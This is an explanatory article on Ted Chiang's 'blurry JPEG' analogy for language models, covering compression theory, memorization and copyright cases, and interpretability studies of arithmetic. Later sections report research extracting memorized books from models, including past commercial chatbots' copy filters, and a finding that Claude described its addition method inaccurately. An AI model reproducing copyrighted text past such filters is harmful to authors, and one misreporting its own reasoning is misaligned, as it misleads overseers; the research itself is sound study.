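# "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web": Ted Chiang's Compression Analogy for Language Models

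## What Chiang argued and how the phrase spread

"ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" is an essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, published in The New Yorker on 9 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Chiang compared ChatGPT to a photograph compressed into a very small file, which keeps the overall picture but loses the exact detail, so software fills the gaps with something that looks right. The phrase became a standard description of language models among skeptics, and machine-learning researchers have disputed it ever since.

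A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network is a long calculation, and the numbers in it that training adjusts, called weights, start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the network text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. The network computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model consists of the weights, with no library of documents attached. To write an answer, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training, in which people rate the model's answers, turns the predictor into a chatbot.

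Compression means storing data in less space. Lossless compression lets software restore the original exactly. For example, it can store a thousand a's in a row as one letter and a count. Computer programs and bank records need this kind, since one wrong character can ruin them. Lossy compression saves much more space by discarding some of the data, so the restored copy is only an approximation. JPEG, the common format for photographs, drops fine variations that the eye hardly notices, and MP3 does something similar for sound. If the file gets too small, the missing data causes errors in the restored copy called compression artifacts, such as blocky smears in a picture or a tinny ring in a song. Most people recognize these at once, but Chiang's argument starts with a machine whose artifacts nobody could see.

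### The copier and the private server

In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The company called in the computer scientist David Kriesel, who later described the affair, including the time he gave Xerox before he went public, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The mathematician Nicholas Higham described another of Kriesel's examples of the fault, in which many 6s came out as 8s, in *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014).

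The wrong numbers were in the scanned image itself, as Infopackets explained in *Flaw Results In Xerox Scanners Making Costly Errors*, so they didn't come from software misreading printed characters. A modern copier is a scanner joined to a printer, and these machines compressed the scan before printing it, using a format called JBIG2. The compression software looks for small patches of the page that resemble each other, stores one, and prints it in place of the others. This works well on ordinary text, because one letter "e" can serve for hundreds. On the floor plan, the software matched three boxes of digits, kept the one that read 14.13, and printed it three times.

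Chiang was interested in the copy because it was sharp but wrong. The builders would have gone back to the original if the labels had been smudged, but the digits were clear, so they had no reason to.

He then asks the reader to imagine being about to lose the Internet forever and wanting to save all the text on the web to a private server that has only one per cent of the space needed. No lossless method will shrink the text that far, so the reader writes a lossy program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead of the words. With almost unlimited computing power, the program can find very subtle regularities and achieve the required compression ratio of a hundred to one. Searching for an exact sentence no longer works, because the server doesn't store the sentences themselves. The reader therefore builds an interface that takes a question and composes an answer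 conveying the gist of what the web had on the subject.

Chiang then points out how much this sounds like ChatGPT. He assumed the one per cent figure for the story and had not measured any model. In the passage that gave the essay its title, he writes that ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web, but if you want the exact original, "all you will ever get is an approximation." Pixel Envy quoted this passage at length in *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*. Because the approximation is grammatical prose, readers usually accept it, and the blur is as hard to notice as it was in the copier's 14.13.

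Chiang uses the compression analogy to explain hallucinations, the fluent, plausible but false statements that models produce. He says they are compression artifacts, which a reader can catch only by checking the original. He also says that models fill gaps by interpolation, which means estimating a missing value from known values on either side of it. Image software does this when it reconstructs a lost pixel from its neighbours. According to Chiang, ChatGPT does it with prose when someone asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

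### Why a lossy copy looks clever

Chiang's most original argument is that, with text, lossy compression looks smarter to readers than lossless compression. If ChatGPT were lossless, it would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, and users would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Because it rephrases, it resembles a student who puts an idea in her own words. Teachers take that as a sign of understanding, and rote repetition as a sign that a student hasn't learned. The model's inability to quote would count as a defect in a storage system, but readers see it as evidence of learning.

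This argument is a good reason to stop treating paraphrase as proof of understanding. But it gives no reason to think understanding is absent, since a student who understood the material would also use her own words. Chiang tried to support that stronger conclusion with the arithmetic mistakes of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Chiang concluded from the analogy that a language model would be a poor replacement for a search engine. He accepted blurriness that came from rewording facts, but not from making them up, and he doubted that engineers could remove the invention and keep the rewording. He also expected machine-written text to make the web itself blurrier, like a photocopy of a photocopy, and good information harder to find. He guessed that OpenAI would keep such text out of the training data for its next model, and said he would think better of a model whose output was good enough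 to train its successor.

Chiang also argued that people trying to write something original, especially students, should not have a model produce the first draft and then work on improving it, as some had suggested. In his view, a writer's own first draft tends to be an original idea badly expressed, and the writer's dissatisfaction with how far the words fall short of the idea guides the rewriting. A model's draft doesn't provide that guidance, because it clearly expresses an idea that wasn't original to begin with. He also argued that nobody learns to write without first producing a good deal of unoriginal work of their own.

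The essay ends by returning to the private server. Chiang says a language model might be worth saving if the Internet were about to vanish, provided it could be kept from fabricating. But the Internet is still there, so he asks "how much use is a blurry jpeg, when you still have the original?"

An early reply in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users before Chiang's article came out, so many people had evidently found the blurry copy useful. That doesn't show that its answers were accurate, which was Chiang's concern. But the reply does expose his question's assumption that people use ChatGPT to look things up. The question has much less force when they are drafting a letter or rewording a paragraph, because the web holds no original of what they want to write.

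### How the phrase spread

The article caught on the day it was published. Dave Pell's newsletter NextDraft called it the article "all my nerd friends are raving about." Simon Willison, a software developer who builds tools with language models, recommended it on his blog in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), calling the comparison "a brilliant analogy" and picking out the passage on interpolation. Three days later, the education scholar Punya Mishra counted it among the best descriptions of the technology in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (2023). Some of the early enthusiasm came from people who wanted a good explanation and had no objection to chatbots.

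Within months the essay had made Chiang a public critic of AI. TIME profiled him in 2023 as one of the sharpest and described the essay as "viral." In April 2024 the science-communication scholar Brigitte Nerlich listed the phrase among "celebrity metaphors," next to the "stochastic parrot" (Nerlich, 2024). That image, from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, describes a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. Chiang's phrase has also appeared in copyright disputes. It was still in use in May 2026, when *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Henriksen, 2026) arranged the metaphors people use for generative AI on a scale from mechanical to mythical and placed the blurry JPEG at the mechanical end, with the calculator for words and the Swiss Army knife.

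Scientists took it up too, though the evidence is indirect. The lawyer and editor Julien Crockett interviewed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik together. Crockett (2025) writes in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* that each of them brought up Chiang when looking for the right framework for discussing AI. He doesn't say whether they mentioned the JPEG analogy, and Gopnik is also interested in Chiang's fiction, particularly a novella about raising digital creatures. Chiang was surprised to hear that they had brought him up, and suggested that the two "might be outliers, compared to scientists as a whole."

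*The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024), a short article in the journal Science, opens with a comparison at the opposite extreme from Chiang's. In it, the neural-network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski likens the arrival of language models to that of a space alien who could talk. In the passage that the news site RightsTech (2024) excerpted, Mitchell takes the variety of metaphors as a sign of how deeply the field disagrees about what these systems are. She also discusses what she calls "AI-as-mind" metaphors, of which the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language* lists familiar examples, including neural networks, machine learning and "artificial intelligence" itself. The blurry JPEG came up, along with the stochastic parrot, when Mitchell discussed her article on the podcast Many Minds. She treats it as one of several contested metaphors and does not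 single it out as the best.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also in Science. They state outright that large models are "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, and cite Chiang for it. They compare the models to market prices, election results and gross domestic product, which are also lossy. A market price reduces many facts about supply and demand to one number, and nobody can recover the facts from the number. Societies rely on such summaries and are sometimes harmed by them. The article gives the example of central banks that watched a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building up.

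Chiang thinks the information lost in compression makes the copy a poor substitute for the original, while Farrell and colleagues think any usable summary must lose something. They add that the models can also reorganize what they summarize, turning a plain argument into ornate prose or the reverse. They agree with Chiang that hallucinations are endemic, and they share his resistance to treating the model as an agent. They call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit," invented characters through which people get at what other people know. Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among the four, put the same view more bluntly on his own site, describing language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

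This helps to explain the phrase's appeal to sceptics. In early 2023, a critic of ChatGPT had to account for both its fluent writing and the simple things it got wrong in the same assured tone. Stressing the errors left the fluency unexplained, while admitting the fluency made the errors look like early problems that would be fixed. Chiang traced both to a single process, which lets the model rephrase anything and also causes it to make things up, so neither fact counts against the other. He also compared the model to an object that nobody mistakes for a person, whereas the field's usual vocabulary (a model "learns," "knows," "hallucinates") encourages people to think of it as one.

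The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* lists the blurry JPEG among phrases weakened by repetition. Its main example is the stochastic parrot, which in the newsletter's view now shows which side a writer is on without arguing for anything. The same can happen to Chiang's phrase when people repeat it without his examples of the copier and the server, as they usually do.

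### Chiang's later versions

In May 2023, Chiang compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey in The New Yorker, but that metaphor was about whom the technology serves and did not revise the JPEG analogy. In the TIME interview that summer, he objected to the word "hallucination" because it implies a mind with sensory experiences. He preferred "confabulation," the term for what people do when they unknowingly make something up to cover a gap in memory. That term also comes from human psychology, so it still suggests a mind, but it fits the JPEG essay's account of gaps filled with plausible material. Chiang also doubted that anyone could stop the confabulation and keep the correct answers, since he did not think "there are fundamentally different processes at work."

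In January 2025 Crockett asked Chiang what he had meant by the blurry JPEG, and Chiang barely mentioned compression in his explanation. A conventional search engine quotes a page and links to it. He said a language model is like a search engine that rephrases the information unreliably, as if the answer came from someone who had read the original without really understanding it. He called the ability to restate anything in any style "genuinely amazing." He also predicted that the models would not become reliable, even with a calculator or a search engine attached, because an unreliable program would still be controlling the tools.

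That prediction goes well beyond the metaphor. A lossy copy can lose only details that nobody asks for, so the metaphor doesn't show how accurate a model can become. Chiang instead based the prediction on research suggesting that more data and computing power were bringing diminishing returns, and on his view that the models could reproduce patterns but not reason.

In The Atlantic on 3 June 2026, Chiang described a chatbot as a program that continues sentences, leaving storage aside (quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026). Given a first line announcing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, the program writes their dialogue. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes him as saying that the "helpful AI chatbot" that answers a user is exactly the same kind of character.

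## In what sense training a language model is lossy compression

Chiang offered compression as an analogy, but information theorists have linked prediction and compression since the 1940s. If a model assigns a piece of text the probability p, software can use the model to store that text in about −log₂(p) bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 takes 10. The bits for each word add up to the total for a passage, so software can store English in little space if the model predicts it well.

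The usual method is arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. The software divides that range into segments, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment for the text's actual first symbol, divides that segment the same way for the second, and repeats this to the end of the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". Its example model gives A a probability of 0.45, which narrows the range to 0–0.45. The letter I, at 0.6, narrows it again to 0.09–0.36. At the end, the software writes down a binary number that lies inside the last segment. The more probable the text is under the model, the wider that segment and the fewer digits it takes to specify a number inside it. To restore the text, software with the same model redraws the segments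 and, at each step, picks the symbol whose segment contains the number.

The restored text is exact no matter how bad the model is, because the stored number corrects every wrong guess. A worse model only makes the number longer. Pretraining makes the actual next piece of text more probable, which is equivalent to making these numbers shorter, so compression is the literal objective of training. Information is lost afterwards, when developers keep the weights but not the corrections.

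Models like ChatGPT can reconstruct text exactly when combined with an arithmetic coder. Chiang wrote that they don't reconstruct it precisely, and gave this as one reason they weren't eligible for the Hutter Prize, a cash award for losslessly compressing a particular gigabyte of Wikipedia. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress the same gigabyte to 8.3% of its original size. The common program gzip compressed it to 32.3%, and the prize record at the time of Chiang's essay was about 11.5%.

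Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it also compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a lossless format made for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, made for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. (The results table in one version of the paper lists 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which are still better than PNG and FLAC.) Chinchilla picked up the patterns in each sample as it went along, since it can hardly have been retrieving stored copies of those photographs.

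These percentages leave out the size of the model itself. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues added that to the compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the total was more than 14,000% of the original. For a network with 3.2 million weights, including the model raised the percentage only from 17.0% to 17.7%. A large model saves more space than it takes up only when it compresses terabytes of data.

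Researchers disagree about whether the model's size should count. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) argues that in Claude Shannon's original formulation it shouldn't, as long as sender and receiver have agreed on the model beforehand. That is reasonable for sending files, but Chiang's private server would have to store the weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a method that counts the size of the training program instead of the finished weights. The receiver starts with the same untrained network as the sender, decodes the first batch of text, trains on it, and uses the slightly better network to decode the next batch. By the end, the receiver has all the training data and the trained model. Nobody would do this in practice, because every decompression would repeat the whole training run. But on this accounting, training is lossless compression,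 and the loss comes from keeping only the model and deleting the compressed file.

### What kind of loss it is

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho partly defended Chiang in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, written soon after the essay appeared. Cho treats compression as replacing a probability distribution over all possible images or texts with a simpler one that takes fewer bits to describe. JPEG does this by turning many slightly different photographs into the same decoded image, which leaves fewer likely images. Training does it by replacing the collection of texts that people wrote with the probabilities that a network computes.

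The simpler distribution can make unlikely what was likely in the original, or make likely something that was never there. In a JPEG, the invented material is only an error, because a photograph is meant to show what was in front of the camera. In a language model, according to Cho, it also makes generalization possible, because a model that gave probability only to its training texts could never write a new sentence. Cho concludes that JPEG and language model training are both lossy compression, and that the interesting question is which aspects of training make the mismatch so useful.

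Cho's definition supports the label "lossy compression" better than it supports Chiang's conclusions. Under this definition, almost any statistical model fitted to data is a lossy compressor of that data, including a straight line drawn through a scatter of points. Cho also notes that the definition gives little information about how many bits it takes to store one particular item, which would matter to someone looking for a particular web page.

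Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tried to measure the loss. Each layer of a network turns a text into a list of numbers, and the researchers estimated how much information those numbers hold about that text and about the text that comes next. At the theoretical optimum, everything kept from the input would help to predict the continuation. Early in the pretraining of OLMo2 7B, an open model, both estimates rose. Later the network slowly lost information about the input and moved towards the optimum. This happened less readily in models with fewer than 7 billion weights. Across six families of open models, those closer to the optimum also tended to score better on benchmarks.

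So training, like JPEG, discards information selectively, dropping whatever doesn't help to predict text. However, Conklin and colleagues measured what happens to a passage as the network processes it. They didn't measure how much of the web the weights hold, and their estimates rest mostly on individual word fragments and very short phrases.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought Chiang had picked the wrong kind of compression. A week after the essay, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (Computational Complexity, 2023), he pointed out that a JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, whereas ChatGPT doesn't have to recreate any particular Wikipedia article, since many other possible articles on the same subject would be as good or better. He compared training to making orange juice concentrate, which removes the water, standing for randomness, so that different water can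 be added later to make juice again.

Fortnow put this in a formula, |p| + log m ≈ K(x). Here x is the actual article, and K(x), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x exactly. The program p, which is |p| bits long, describes a set of m possible articles that includes x, and picking x out of that set takes log m bits (to base 2). The two parts together specify x exactly, so their sum can't fall much below K(x), and the formula holds when the description has practically no waste. The shortest program that prints x would satisfy it too, with a set of one member, so Fortnow asks for the smallest p that works.

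Suppose the shortest exact description of an article takes 10,000 bits, and 4,000 of them describe what makes something a good article on that subject. The other 6,000 specify which of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ equally good articles it is. Those 6,000 bits are Fortnow's water, and they play the same role as the corrections in an arithmetic coder. Without them, the model writes a different article, which in Fortnow's view is no worse.

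That works for wording but not for facts. A biography can open in many acceptable ways, but its subject has only one date of birth. If the weights don't hold the date, the set they describe includes biographies with all sorts of dates, most of them wrong, and the model will produce one of these. Fortnow allowed for such errors, because no algorithm can find the ideal p in general and a usable p also has to run quickly, so real systems "may never be ideal." A commenter on Computational Complexity countered that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the training data, not its exact bytes. If so, Fortnow and Chiang disagreed less than they seemed to about answering questions, where Chiang also accepted rewording. But Chiang objected to filling the web with reworded material, even if none of it was invented.

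### Testing the ratio of a hundred to one

The private server in Chiang's analogy has room for one per cent of the web's text. A real model has far less room relative to its training text. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. At about four characters per token, that is 60 terabytes of text.

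How much of this the weights can hold depends on how many bits each one stores. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small networks on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorizing them. They computed how many bits the strings would take to store with and without the trained network, and counted the difference as memorized. The total rose as they added strings, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

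Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per weight in tests with made-up facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) accordingly takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-string test on its own small networks and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. The measurements give the following figures for the 8-billion-weight Llama.

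| Bits stored per weight | Total capacity | Training text to capacity | Words of text per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the whole file) | 16 GB | 3,750 to 1 | 90 |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 GB | 17,000 to 1 | 390 |
| 2 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 GB | 30,000 to 1 | 690 |
| 0.785 (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 GB | 76,000 to 1 | 1,800 |

These figures are rough. The networks that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most 20 million weights, so applying their result to Llama means extrapolating by a factor of 400. Morris and colleagues also give the size of the 15 trillion tokens as about 7 terabytes. That is probably a mistake, since it would be less than half a byte per token, but even then the ratio would be nearly 2,000 to one. Some of the reduction loses no information, because text is repetitive. At the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, 60 terabytes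 would compress losslessly to about 5. The remaining reduction, about 1,400 to one, would have to come from discarding information.

Chiang's ratio assumed too much storage for the amount of text, probably by a factor of more than a hundred. One bit for every 390 words is too little to record which of three subjects those words are about, let alone a blurred copy of them. The blurry JPEG analogy therefore overstates how much the model stores of the average web page, since most of what the weights keep must be what many pages have in common.

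Despite this average, a model has plenty of room to store some of its training data exactly, though not most of it. In *AI as a Compression Problem*, the blogger dkg calculated that a model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, could hold half a million losslessly compressed books the length of *Moby-Dick*. With 3.6 usable bits per weight, it could hold about 110,000.

### Texts that come back word for word

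Chiang said of his imaginary server that "you'll never get an exact match," and said much the same of ChatGPT. But later that year, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, citing examples of GPT-4 reproducing hundreds of words from Times articles with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model with its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains that day's Times, if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the digits into English.

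Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files are in the Computer*, answer that the text must already be in the model. They call a piece of training data memorized when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it, and they call it extraction when someone intentionally gets the model to output that copy. They argue that memorization happens during training and that a prompt only reveals it. They also stress that much of what models learn is not memorization. This gives a better version of Chiang's analogy, in which some texts are blurred far more than others.

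Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much memorization varies. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens, about 37 words, exactly as printed. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

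Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled across Books3. Yet extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and still covered 43% when the researchers counted only passages the model would generate with a probability of at least one half. Coverage stayed below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. In a separate test, the researchers got Llama to generate almost the whole of *Harry Potter* in one run, and the output differed from the book mainly in spacing, italics and British spelling.

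Cooper and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the prompts were supplying the text. They applied the same procedure to books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. If the prompts had been the source, the procedure should have reproduced these books too. In one of the novels, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near the threshold, and those appear in many other places.

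Commercial chatbots' filters against this sort of copying don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from four commercial models. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

A higher figure comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that number because the paper counted matches as short as five words, pooled them across a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the passages it was looking for. A good writer of English would produce many five-word matches under those conditions. Cooper accepts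 that the paper also found some genuine matches hundreds of words long. Cooper published the criticism because people preparing lawsuits had asked about using the paper as evidence.

Unlike JPEG, the compression objective gives a reason to expect such unevenness. If a passage appears on a thousand web pages, storing it in the weights saves space in the compressed training data at every occurrence, so repeated passages save more than those that appear once. Storing a much-copied book also takes little of a large model's capacity. *Moby-Dick*, losslessly compressed, would take up about one part in 75,000 of the capacity of a 70-billion-weight model at 3.6 bits per weight. Consistent with this, Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, from several companies, had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain quotations that appear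 widely on the Internet. Repetition isn't the whole explanation, though, because models of similar size differed widely in how much of the same book they had memorized.

### Compression in court

Copyright plaintiffs have used the analogy to argue that training is not fair use. In the United States, copying a work without permission can be fair use, and courts are more likely to find that it is when the use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or meaning. At a hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic in May 2025, the plaintiffs argued that training is not transformative because it takes the expressive content of books and ends up "compressing it down into a model." The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) made a similar case to the public, describing lossy compression as a more accurate account of these models than learning and citing the extraction studies as proof that the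 models store copies.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, which quotes the hearing and mentions Chiang's essay, the law professor Matthew Sag calls the label "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading." Computer scientists could just as well call the process abstraction or learning. To everyone else, compression means MP3s, JPEGs and ZIP files, which people use interchangeably with the originals. Those formats also apply the same fixed rules about what detail to discard to every file, whereas it is hard to predict what a language model will memorize, and finding one book in it doesn't show that the others are there. Sag thinks a court has to ask how much of a given work the model retained, and whether that material appears in the outputs of the product people actually use.

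The measurements support him on most books, and Llama's ability to recite *Harry Potter* does very little to help *Sandman Slim*'s author. But for *Harry Potter* itself, Llama 3.1 70B works much like a compressed file, and calling its training "abstraction" would be misleading.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in a German court over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot returned large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions. On 11 November 2025 the court largely agreed and upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

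According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI because it was convinced that the models behind ChatGPT had memorized the lyrics and contained them in reproducible form, which it held was already a reproduction under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that an exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI because the court applied it to copies made while assembling the training data, but not to training the model. The Atlantic reports that the judge compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files.

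The American judges in Bartz and in Kadrey's case against Meta, both decided in 2025, didn't have such evidence. They found that training can be fair use, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the lack of compelling proof that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' books. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) observes that the Munich court, by contrast, relied heavily on computer-science research into memorization. The Munich case has since gone to the Higher Regional Court on appeal.

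## Whether a model only interpolates between texts it has seen

Chatbots copy little of what they write, and Chiang explained much of the rest as interpolation. He says ChatGPT takes two points in "lexical space" and writes the text that lies between them. His example, which combines a lost sock with the Declaration of Independence, opens with the Declaration's "When in the Course of human events" and continues with a man separating his garments from their mates.

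Nobody can average two pieces of writing the way image software averages two shades of grey to fill in a lost pixel. A brightness of 110 is halfway between 100 and 120, but no word is halfway between "sock" and "liberty". The parody works because the separated socks take the place of the separating peoples in the Declaration of Independence, so the model had to match the two stories piece by piece. Saying that the parody lies "between" the two texts describes the result reasonably well, but doesn't explain how the model produced it.

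The claim is easier to test on tasks where the right answer depends on a rule rather than on resemblance to nearby examples. Arithmetic is one such task, and Chiang uses it as an example.

### The calculator argument

Chiang introduced his arithmetic example by discussing the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia. Marcus Hutter, the AI researcher who offers it, believes better compression will help create human-level AI, partly because the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang imagined a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it, he wrote, would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could then solve sums that were never in the file. Likewise, a program that knows that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many of the words on pages about physics.

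Two random five-digit numbers take about 33 bits to store, and their sum takes about 17 more if the software can't add. A program that can add doesn't need to store the sum, which shortens each line by about a third. It still has to store the two numbers, because no rule predicts them.

Chiang concedes that good compression can produce a calculator, so calling a language model a compressor doesn't settle whether it has learned arithmetic or only an approximation of it. Answering that question takes evidence. Chiang wrote that GPT-3 almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but got only 10% right with five digits and apparently failed to carry the 1.

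Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind. It got these percentages of the additions right:

| Digits in each number | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 100% |
| 3 | 34% | 80% |
| 4 | 4% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9% |

Chiang's numbers are accurate, but they describe GPT-3's best performance, when it was given solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, it got almost every five-digit sum wrong.

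Brown and colleagues also searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Chiang agreed that GPT-3 wasn't simply remembering answers. Both he and Brown's team noticed its failures to carry, but Brown's team drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his, that the model was attempting the calculation. Their conclusion explains the errors better than interpolation does. Averaging nearby sums would give answers that are a little off, with no pattern. Forgetting to carry in 47 + 38 gives 75, which is exactly 10 too low, and a system makes that error only if it handles the columns separately, so GPT-3 seems to have learned part of the rule.

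Chiang added that the web contains explanations of carrying, which GPT-3 couldn't use. Three months before his essay, *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) showed that a close relative of GPT-3 could use such an explanation if it was in the prompt. The prompt included every step of addition, with carries, for sums of up to five digits. The model then followed the procedure on numbers of up to 19 digits, with about 90% accuracy. Pretraining hadn't taught it to do this without the written steps.

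### How networks add

Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether they have found a rule, because accuracy alone can't show this. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It first memorized those and got almost all the others wrong. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it began to get the others right too.

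The researchers found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. Neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart on a single circle, so it uses five, each with a different step size, or frequency, *k*. For every candidate answer *c* to the problem *a* + *b*, it calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) on each circle and adds up the results. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest total. Removing any of the five circles made the network worse, while removing the other, unused frequencies made it slightly better.

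This is a calculator, though only for 113 numbers. It is also hard to describe as interpolation, because the network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 41 comes between 40 and 42, and had to learn the order first. It moved from memorizing to the rule under a penalty on large weights, which was smaller for one general method than for thousands of separate answers. This is the process Chiang described in his argument about the million sums.

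In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, answers 36 + 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, followed which parts influenced which, and checked the result by suppressing parts of the original. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other handles only the last digits and has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

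So Claude combined a rule of thumb for the size of the sum with an exact table for its last digit. The rule of thumb resembles interpolation, but the table doesn't, and without the table the answer would often be wrong. Claude also used the table to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number, where nobody had written a sum. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. The textbook explanation it had learned was different from the way it had learned to add, which fits what Chiang noticed about GPT-3.

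Other studies disagree about how language models do arithmetic, though nobody has found a model that simply averages nearby sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the arithmetic of several open models to a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to a certain range or pattern of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models use circles much like those in Nanda's tiny network.

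### Learning a new function from the prompt

GPT-3 gets better at a task when its prompt includes a few solved examples, even though its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning, and it poses a problem for Chiang's analogy because the image in a JPEG doesn't improve when other photographs are supplied. But the examples may only help the model retrieve something it has already stored.

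In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to rule that out. They trained a far smaller network of the same type as GPT-3 on numbers alone. For each prompt, they picked 20 random hidden multipliers. Each example in the prompt listed 20 random numbers, followed by the total from multiplying each number by its multiplier and adding the results. The network then had to predict the total for a new list. Because every prompt had its own multipliers, the network could succeed only by working them out from the examples.

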